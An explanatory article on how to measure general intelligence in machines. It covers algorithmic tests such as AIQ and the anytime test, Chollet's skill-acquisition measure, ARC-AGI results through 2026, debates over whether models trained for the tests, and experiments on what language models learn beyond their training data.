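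According to The Decoder, LeCun said in 2026 that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. This is close to Goertzel's definition of AGI, although LeCun rejects the term.

With enough study, the beginner might meet every parity definition in the table, but the veteran could study for just as long and still fail the definitions based on learning, unless somebody changed the way it learns.

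## Tests drawn from the space of computable environments

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, but researchers can estimate it by testing the agent on a random sample from the infinite class of environments. To draw the sample, they have to choose a reference machine, which determines how often each environment comes up. They also need a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and time limits, because some programs never stop. They have to keep the chosen environments unknown to the agent and its builders, or the test will measure preparation instead of inference.

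Early tests calculated complexity by brute force. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, asks for the next letter in a series generated by a short program. It ranks the series by a version of complexity that counts running time as well as program length. Legg and Veness (2011) reported in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that calculating this complexity for one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. They also objected that a test made of fixed sequences leaves out exploration, because the agent's actions don't change what it sees next.

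### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness's own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is interactive and never calculates complexity. It draws programs at random, and as in Solomonoff induction, a program of *L* bits has probability 2^(−*L*). The sample is therefore already weighted towards simplicity, and the score is a plain average:

AIQ(π) = (1/*N*) Σ *V̂*(π, *pᵢ*),

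where *p*₁ to *p_N* are the random programs and *V̂* is the reward that agent π earns in one trial with each. Every program that computes an environment adds to its weight, not just the shortest. An environment with one 5-bit program and two 6-bit programs gets 1/32 + 2/64 = 1/16, twice the weight it would get from its Kolmogorov complexity.

The reference machine runs a modified version of BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. The test works as follows:

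1. Write a random program, symbol by symbol, until the symbol for "end" comes up. A random first bit determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards.
2. Delete pointless code, such as an instruction to add 1 followed by one to subtract 1. Discard the program if it never reads input or never writes output.
3. In each cycle, put the agent's latest and earlier actions on the input tape and run the program. The first number it writes, rescaled to between −100 and 100, is the reward, and the second is the observation. An attempt to write more ends the cycle.
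4. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. About 90% of programs stay within this limit.
5. Let the agent play for a fixed number of cycles, and average the results over all programs.

For example, a three-symbol program can copy the agent's latest action into both the reward and the observation. If tape cells hold the numbers 0 to 4, action 4 earns a reward of 100 and action 0 earns −100. The first bit can reverse these signs, which gives two versions of the environment. An agent that always chooses 4 averages zero over the two versions, while one that tries both actions and keeps to the better one earns nearly 100 in each. Any agent that ignores its rewards has an expected AIQ score of zero, however skilled it is, because it loses in one version what it gains in the other.

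### The ranking and how far to trust it

Legg and Veness tested six agents. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, they finished in this order:

| Rank | Agent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
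| 4 | Q(0) | Keeps a table of how valuable each action is after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random and scores zero |

Legg and Veness used 10,000 programs per agent, except for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation, and reported approximate 95% confidence intervals. Sampling error shrinks slowly as the number of programs grows. If an agent's results had a standard deviation of 50 points across programs, a simple random sample of 10,000 would give a margin of about one point either side, and halving that margin would take 40,000. They reduced the error by sampling more heavily where results varied most and by running every program with both reward signs.

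Legg and Veness expected this order, which is reassuring but not a severe test, since several of the agents are refinements of others on the list. The order also depended on episode length. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, and attempts to modify it to do well there failed. They also chose the agents' settings by trying many settings on the test, so the scores measure what each method can do after being tuned to BF environments.

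Changing the number of symbols on the tape, the order of reward and observation, or the time limit made no qualitative difference to their results. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiment and got similar results for the four simpler learning agents but different ones for MC-AIXI. The number of available actions also seemed to matter, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough. In a review of the field, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský still considered AIQ the most suitable practical method available.

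In a sample of 200,000 usable environment programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and many of those with about 30 incomprehensible. They worried most about the reference machine. They argued that a simple, natural machine would give sensible results, but acknowledged that they had tried only one, BF.

### The anytime intelligence test

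Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed a more thorough revision of Legg and Hutter's measure. They wanted one test that would work for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability, and that would give a rough score whenever an examiner stopped it. They called it the anytime intelligence test.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first objected to the weights. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of up to 4 bits would account for about 95% of the score. Many environments are also useless for a test because nothing the agent does affects its reward. They therefore accept only *reward-sensitive* environments, in which an agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes the fork at which one wrong turn permanently ends all reward, but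 it allows mistakes that an agent can never fully undo, since mistakes in real life are often irreversible.

In place of Kolmogorov complexity they use

*Kt*max = program length + log₂(longest response time),

where the response time is the number of steps the program takes to answer an action, over a limited number of interactions. A 20-bit program that never needs more than 1,024 steps has a *Kt*max of 30 bits. Slow environments therefore count as complex and rarely come up.

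The anytime test also drops the rule that total reward cannot exceed 1. Under that rule, most environments give their rewards early, which favours hasty agents. Instead, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and an agent acting at random must average zero reward in every environment. The score is an average, so an agent cannot raise it just by acting more often.

Averaging creates a new loophole, because an agent could act at random until its average happened to be positive and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe close it by counting only a fraction of the agent's actions, equal to the fraction of the available time that had passed when it last acted. If an agent takes 100 actions in the first quarter of its time and then stops, only the first 25 count, and an agent that stops after one lucky action scores zero.

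The test adapts to the agent taking it. It begins with the simplest environments and a very short time limit, perhaps a microsecond, which then grows. Complexity rises after a positive result and falls after a negative one, and no environment is repeated. A person could not act at all in the first few rounds, but would soon reach environments that last seconds or minutes. A second version ignores the agent's speed, so an agent that does badly on the first version and well on the second is slow but capable.

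These changes make the measure usable but somewhat less general. For example, they exclude the traps that prevent any agent from being perfect everywhere, and environments that take too long to run. The measure still depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Twenty people and a learning program

Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms on a universal test. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried to find out with a simplified, non-adaptive version of the anytime test. They compared 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50, with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation.

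In each exercise, the player moves between cells that two other characters, Good and Evil, also visit. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, and each follows a repeating list of moves. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on screen, and had to work out which character was which. Each test had seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps per exercise, for a total of 350 steps. Each person took a different one of the 20 tests, and Q-learning was run on all of them.

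| | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

Humans and Q-learning both did clearly better than random play, which averages zero, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51). The experiment was too small to show that they were equal. The 95% confidence interval implied by its test statistic runs from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for the humans. Rewards fell as the characters' lists of moves became harder to compress, with a correlation of −0.26 for humans and −0.44 for Q-learning.

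### Whether the tie discredits the test

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test scores did not reflect the difference between it and people. They suspected that the problem was the distribution of environments, which favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction almost impossible. They recommended giving more weight to environments that require social skills or knowledge built up over time. Legg and Veness suspected that the problem was the particular environments used, because these had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also pointed out that the environments no longer came from a machine able to run any program.

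The first argument assumes that a good test must put humans far ahead, but a universal test is not supposed to use humans as its standard. If people owe much of their everyday advantage to what they already know about objects, animals and one another, then a test that makes this knowledge useless *should* narrow the gap. On this reading, the result supports Goertzel's view that human intelligence is narrow.

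But this support is thin, because nine cells and two characters walking in loops are a minute part of the space of computable environments, and a method can do well there and fail almost everywhere else. Q-learning also had a small advantage. The experimenters chose its two settings from 400 combinations, each tried in 1,000 practice sessions on similar environments. That choice conveys less than 9 bits of information, but the people had no practice. They could, however, carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next.

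A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The designers avoided symbols with an obvious meaning, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil. They could run the same exercises with and without such symbols, or present them as a story about food and a predator. If people pulled far ahead in the story version, prior knowledge would explain much of their usual advantage. Otherwise, the environments themselves would more likely explain the tie.

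### Language models and random programs

Recent tests of language models mostly use sequences instead of interactive environments. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs of 13 or fewer instructions for a machine that resembles BF and has five types of instruction. They could then calculate exactly what a predictor like Solomonoff's, restricted to these programs, would conclude from any set of examples, so their standard of comparison had no sampling error.

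In one of the tasks, a model receives up to eight inputs and outputs of a hidden program and has to predict the output for a new input. The ideal predictor was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. The language models averaged 62% after eight, and the best reached 92%. The typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as necessary on the problems it solved. Of the wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output in the examples.

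The models also sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an additional example. This happened 6,545 times over 98 complete runs, compared with 13,702 switches from wrong to right. The ideal predictor switched from right to wrong 46 times and from wrong to right 406 times, and after each loss it later returned to the right answer.

Ozelim and Zenil then compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible outputs with the ideal probabilities. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the ideal than a predictor that treats 0, 1 and "end" as equally likely at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% of answers right but scored 0.33 for its probabilities, on a scale where that simple predictor scores 0.5 and the ideal predictor scores 1.

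This second result is less damaging than it sounds, because the ideal predictor knows which machine produced the examples and the language models were not told. The models may have reasoned well from a different prior, and Ozelim and Zenil note that no experiment has yet described the machine to them. Selecting sampled outputs by length also distorted the ideal predictor's estimates of when an output would end, although 69 of 80 runs still did worse than the simple predictor when only the 0s and 1s counted. The lost answers are harder to attribute to a different prior, because under any prior, further examples that fit the true rule never make that rule less probable.

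### Language models as the reference machine

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) returned to the C-test and replaced its minimal machine with a language model. In the new version, C-test ONE, programs are English descriptions, such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". The examinee sees the start of a sequence and must give the next five terms.

The difficulty of a sequence is the lowest score, in bits, of any hint that enables the reference model to continue it. The score adds the hint's improbability under the model, given the sequence, to the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model needs to work out the answer. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 that takes 4,096 tokens scores 10 + 12 = 22 bits. Because the examiner generates the sequence from a rule it already has, a weak model can set and check problems that much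 stronger models cannot solve.

The test also excludes sequences with two reasonable continuations. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c*, if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or with *d*, if every letter after the first appears twice. Rival rules, such as the polynomial that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, must be clearly more complex to describe than the intended one.

Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and its estimated success rate dropped below one in three at 190 bits. The hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits, so the scale could measure stronger models, although few sequences lie in that range.

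Changing the reference machine altered the ranking. With Qwen3-14B, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell below one in three at 171 bits and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. With Phi-4, another small model, Gemini fell below that level at 162 bits and Claude at 174. The gaps are small and the two machines accepted different sets of sequences, so the reversal may be partly chance. But both were ordinary machines that nobody had designed to favour either model.

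Using a language model also makes the test depend on cultural knowledge. Knowing the days of the week can make a sequence easy in C-test ONE but gives no advantage in BF, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. The test is therefore better at comparing systems that share our culture than at measuring generality across all computable environments. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, instead aims for a test that does not depend on human questions. Hernández-Orallo objects that it uses a fixed list of mostly binary sequences and does not exclude rival continuations.

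### Games and the problem of secrecy

Games require exploration, which sequence tests leave out. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tests language models on 118 two-dimensional games, written in a language that lets programs generate an endless supply of new games and levels. But the model receives the rules in words, so it has to apply them rather than discover them. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) proposes using games so unfamiliar that a player must build a new model of how the game world works, and measuring how quickly the player does so. ARC-AGI-3 withholds its rules, but people designed its games, so they are not a random sample of computable environments.

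Generating new environments no longer guarantees that they are unfamiliar, either. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a method that trains models on the output of programs for a machine much like BF. A model trained this way could take a test like AIQ without having seen any of the test's programs, and each program might follow a rule new to everyone. But the programs would come from much the same process as the model's training data, so by the usual definition they would not be out of distribution. To guard against this, an examiner could keep the reference machine secret as well as the programs, because a different machine makes different environments common.

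## Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

An examiner has to keep environments secret because anyone who knows them in advance can store the answers. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 games in which the same moves always have the same effects. A program that stores the winning moves for each game will get a perfect score, yet it infers nothing and would be useless in any other game. A test of a million games would only require a longer list. A system can therefore succeed at a very wide range of tasks without inferring anything beyond its training data.

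Legg and Hutter's measure includes infinitely many environments, so no list of prepared answers could cover them all. But most of the measure's weight falls on a few very simple environments, so a program with prepared answers for those could score very well if it could recognise which one it was in.

Programs of this kind exist. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, the third of which consists of unfamiliar video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's description of that test, reports that the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human players' moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the same games by learning from manuals that another model, GPT-5.6, had written.

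### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet describes two ways to give a system skill. A developer can build in knowledge, for example by writing the solutions to test puzzles into the code, or add training data. His example of the second is a table that stores past situations with good responses and, in a new situation, looks up the most similar one. The table generalises slightly, and more data never makes it generalise further. With unlimited data, however, it can master any video game, because some stored situation will always be close enough.

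Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. In simplified notation, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G* / (*P* + *E*)].

The "solution" to a task is the shortest program that does it well enough, and Chollet measures information about the solution by Kolmogorov complexity. The terms are:

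- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it.
- *C* is a *curriculum*, meaning one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula after which the system solves the task, so a system that fails half the time loses credit for those failures.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
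- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again each time it reappears.
- *G* is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution still missing after one combines the untrained system with the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

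The veteran and the beginner, the two imaginary systems that took up a new card game, illustrate this. Suppose the shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 bits long. The veteran already has 600 of those bits from other games but has to see each missing bit ten times to learn it. The beginner has only 200 but learns each missing bit after seeing it once.

| | Veteran | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
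| Known before training | 600 bits | 200 bits |
| Priors, *P* | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Relevant information received | 4,000 bits | 800 bits |
| Experience, *E* | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Missing from the untrained system and simplest training program | 300 bits | 600 bits |
| Generalisation difficulty, *G* | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *G* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.065 | 0.60 |

If both end up playing equally well, the beginner's score for this task is about nine times the veteran's. Under the formula, a system that starts with the whole solution stored has a *G* of zero, so it scores zero however well it plays.

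Oddly, though, continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 earns no credit under this measure. The simplest rule that fits those numbers also gives the right next number, 10, so *G* is zero. Chollet intends this, because he thinks preparing for surprises takes more information than fitting past data does. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simplest rule, "true above zero", fits both but gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and gives a new point the label of the nearer one gets it right. Still, finding the simplest rule can be very hard, and a measure of inference ought to give some credit for it.

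Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because *P*, *E* and *G* all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, and on the shortest solution to each task, which is usually unknown. The calculation also requires a list of every possible curriculum with its probability, which nobody can produce. Whoever applies the formula must choose the remaining terms, ω and θ, and the set of tasks. Chollet says it is generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He suggests comparing systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, to see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill.

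Chollet also limits the tasks to human ones. Like Goertzel, he considers humans highly specialised, noting that they can solve shape-packing puzzles in two or three dimensions but effectively not in four. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He does not claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it.

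### Coloured grids

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids as examples. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second from scratch, including choosing its size. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle.

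The design tries to control what the formula would measure:

- *Priors.* The tasks assume only "core knowledge", which is close to what humans know innately. It covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, but not language or pictures of real things.
- *Experience.* Each task has its own rule and only a few examples of it.
- *Generalisation difficulty.* Developers never see 200 of the 1,000 tasks. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because a developer might otherwise reverse-engineer the program that generated them and so solve them all.

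Chollet admitted that he had not quantified how much generalisation the ARC tasks required or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. He also acknowledged that the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

The score is the share of tasks solved. It measures skill under restrictions that should make it hard to gain that skill through built-in knowledge or extensive training, but it doesn't account for what a system learned beforehand. This omission matters a great deal for language models, because nobody has fully examined their training data. It mattered less in 2020, when the winner of the first public contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations.

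ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps. People need about five minutes for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds in the first test. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, scored 3%. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

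### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested a better format, in which the test-taker would try things out, get feedback, and be scored by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to this. Each of its games shows a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions. It has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

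The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the Foundation tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of a comparison using Kolmogorov complexity, where a shared rule shortens the joint description. Except on the easy opening levels, random play must not win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

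Besides the 25 public games, there are 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for an annual contest. The Foundation made the private games harder and deliberately out of distribution relative to the public ones. It bases its claim that humans can solve all the games on tests in which ten members of the public tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level.

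The scoring compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the player needs *a*, the level's score is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score as 115% in the text, although its printed formula would allow 132%.

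Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the levels contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A player that completes the first three in as many actions as a human and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as a human scores only 25%.

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation expected this method to allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI. The method measures something like Chollet's *E*, because every action provides experience of the game, but it does not measure *P*. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out that only actions in the game count, not thinking. A machine that simulates a million possible moves before making one is counted as taking one action. This is consistent with Chollet's definition, since his formula also leaves out computation,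 but it favours systems that can think for a long time.

### The rise in scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player that completed only the first level of each five-level game, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would have scored 1.7%. Eight months later, the leading models scored close to the maximum.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
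|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

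Most of these figures come from the Foundation's own pages, including ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The standard scores for the last three models in the table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results the Foundation released on 4 December. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. The Foundation's results table does not list the setup for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match the scores from their adapted runs.

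In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had pressed for these changes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning retained. The Decoder reports that the Foundation defended a standard setup without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models.

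The Foundation now publishes both scores. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. The adapted score is more informative for judging inference, because the setup adds no knowledge of the games and only lets the model remember what it has already worked out. A person would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

When software contains a strategy, its designers supply part of the skill. Before the launch, researchers built software around three of the public games. Using this software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a further one.

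ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded. But once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a human. GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it invented while playing.

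The model is a better learner than the median successful player when measured by actions, but far worse when measured by cost. Its best run cost about $340 per game, whereas the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Neither measure includes what the model or the person learned before the test.

### The charge that laboratories practised for the test

Chollet and his colleagues at the Foundation think training on similar puzzles explains much of models' success on the two grid tests. They describe a simple method in *ARC-AGI-3*. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, covering the kinds of task on the test so densely that a model would hardly need to adapt to a new one. They believe this has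 happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation's prompt contained the numbers but did not mention ARC-AGI or the colour code. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

This strongly suggests that the model had learned from ARC material, but not necessarily from millions of puzzles generated by Google. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and the model could have learned the code from them or from discussions of them. Contestants have openly trained models on generated puzzles. The team that won the 2025 contest trained a small model this way and adapted it further during the test, but scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

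Results from small models trained on little data also indicate how much earlier training matters. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the test is still far from solved if one counts data efficiency and excludes large language models and systems that use huge amounts of generated data. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026. The best commercial models score around 95%, but they are vastly larger and use more computation, so earlier training cannot explain the whole gap.

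### Whether learning a family of tasks is generalisation

One reply to the charge is that such practice produces a general ability. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a system that has practised on a million puzzles still has to work out the rule of the next one. Chollet's own paper partly supports this. He writes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it is really a "meta-task" that involves acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. Vakde similarly describes ARC as a test of learning to learn.

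Whether a high score shows more than stored answers depends on how much the hidden puzzles differ from the practised ones. If each puzzle combines three operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the largest shape", from a list of 500, there are 125 million ordered combinations. A model that has practised on a million has seen less than 1% of them. If it solves nearly all the others, it has learned to identify and combine operations rather than recall stored answers. But if each puzzle used a single operation, a million practice puzzles would cover the whole list about 2,000 times. Real ARC tasks have no fixed list of operations, and nobody outside the laboratories knows what the models practised on.

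Both sides can be partly right, because they mean different quantities. A model that handles new combinations generalises, whatever its training. In Chollet's formula, however, its practice has increased *P* and reduced *G* for every puzzle of that family, so the same success earns a lower score. The charge is therefore a stronger objection to the models' efficiency than to the claim that they infer rules they have not seen. People also have prior practice, including years of looking at shapes and playing games, and nobody has measured that either.

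For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made it harder to train for the test by keeping most of the games secret and different from the public ones, but laboratories can still train on games in the same format. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, which makes targeted training plausible but does not prove it. Gains seemed smaller on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.

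Leaked games are another possible explanation, because testing a commercial model requires sending the semi-private games to its provider. The Foundation considers the risk small. It has also brought in an academic panel to audit its testing, although five AI laboratories sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's announcement.

The annual contest is better evidence against a leak, because its entries run offline and the games are fully private. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, built on an open model, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents try a few actions at a time, test guesses about the rules, and keep files of confirmed and rejected hypotheses. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The designers built the system for this type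 of game, so some of the skill is theirs, but they could not have supplied rules they had never seen.

Together, these results are good evidence that current systems can discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. In Chollet's terms this is at least broad generalisation, and it is developer-aware generalisation where the designers had not seen the games either. It is less clear whether this is the kind of leap Goertzel means, because the grid, the controls and the assumed core knowledge stay the same from game to game, and models have had public examples of all three. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

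The Foundation could help separate better inference from practice with the format by running models from before March 2026 in the adapted setup. If they did well, their low scores at the launch would mostly reflect lost reasoning. If they did badly, the rise would have to come from a change in the later models, which might be targeted training or a more general improvement. Three of the games had been public since July 2025, so even the earlier models might have had some practice. ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation plans to launch in early 2027, should provide a cleaner comparison if it tests models that finished training before anyone outside the Foundation had seen its format. Its tasks are meant to require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules.

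## Whether current AI systems infer beyond their training data

Success at unfamiliar games is one kind of evidence on whether AI systems can make the leaps Goertzel has in mind. Other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know what the training data contained, and from new mathematical results that AI systems have produced since May 2026.

### Goertzel's assessment of language models

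In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (September 2023), Goertzel concluded that language models of the GPT-4 generation do not infer beyond their training data. He called them "closed-scope" AI, able to handle only some of the tasks that people have put examples of on the Internet. Their scope is limited to what people knew when the developers collected the text, though it can look like generality because it is broader than any one person's. He argued that humans are more open-ended, which is why so much of the Internet concerns things that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

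Goertzel also doubted that these models could reason at length, because each step had a decent chance of being nonsense and one bad step spoils the rest. A model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 20-step argument without an error 82% of the time, but a 1,000-step argument only 0.004% of the time. He expected that no variation on the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, would reach the level of PhD research in this respect.

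His third complaint was that the models combine surface features instead of concepts. In an example he took from his colleague Alexey Potapov, an image generator can draw glowing pink grass, which does not exist, by mixing things it has seen. But it cannot draw a spaceship using gravity to manoeuvre unless it has seen pictures of one, because it would have to work out how spaceships and gravity behave.

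The forecast about research has failed in mathematics, where language models have since solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Goertzel did not change his overall view quickly, and in 2025 he still considered the models' objectives too narrow. His claim about scope is harder to test, since any success might mean that the scope was larger than it seemed. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the training data themselves.

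### Experiments with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles. The models wrote out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, so there are four possible pairs.

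When models trained on three pairs were tested on the fourth, they wrote the right intermediate steps every time but almost never the right answer. Models trained on the two different operations in only one order, then tested on the reverse order, wrote the steps they had learned. Those steps were wrong, but every answer was right because both orders give the same result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

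Zhao and colleagues' experiment is a severe test of models with very narrow training. The models saw only three pairs of operations, which do not establish that operations can be combined freely. They also prove an upper limit on a model's error that depends on the distance between the training and test distributions, measured from 0 to 1. Because this is only an upper limit, a large distance doesn't imply a large error. Once the distance passes one half, the limit is higher than the worst possible error, so it no longer constrains the error.

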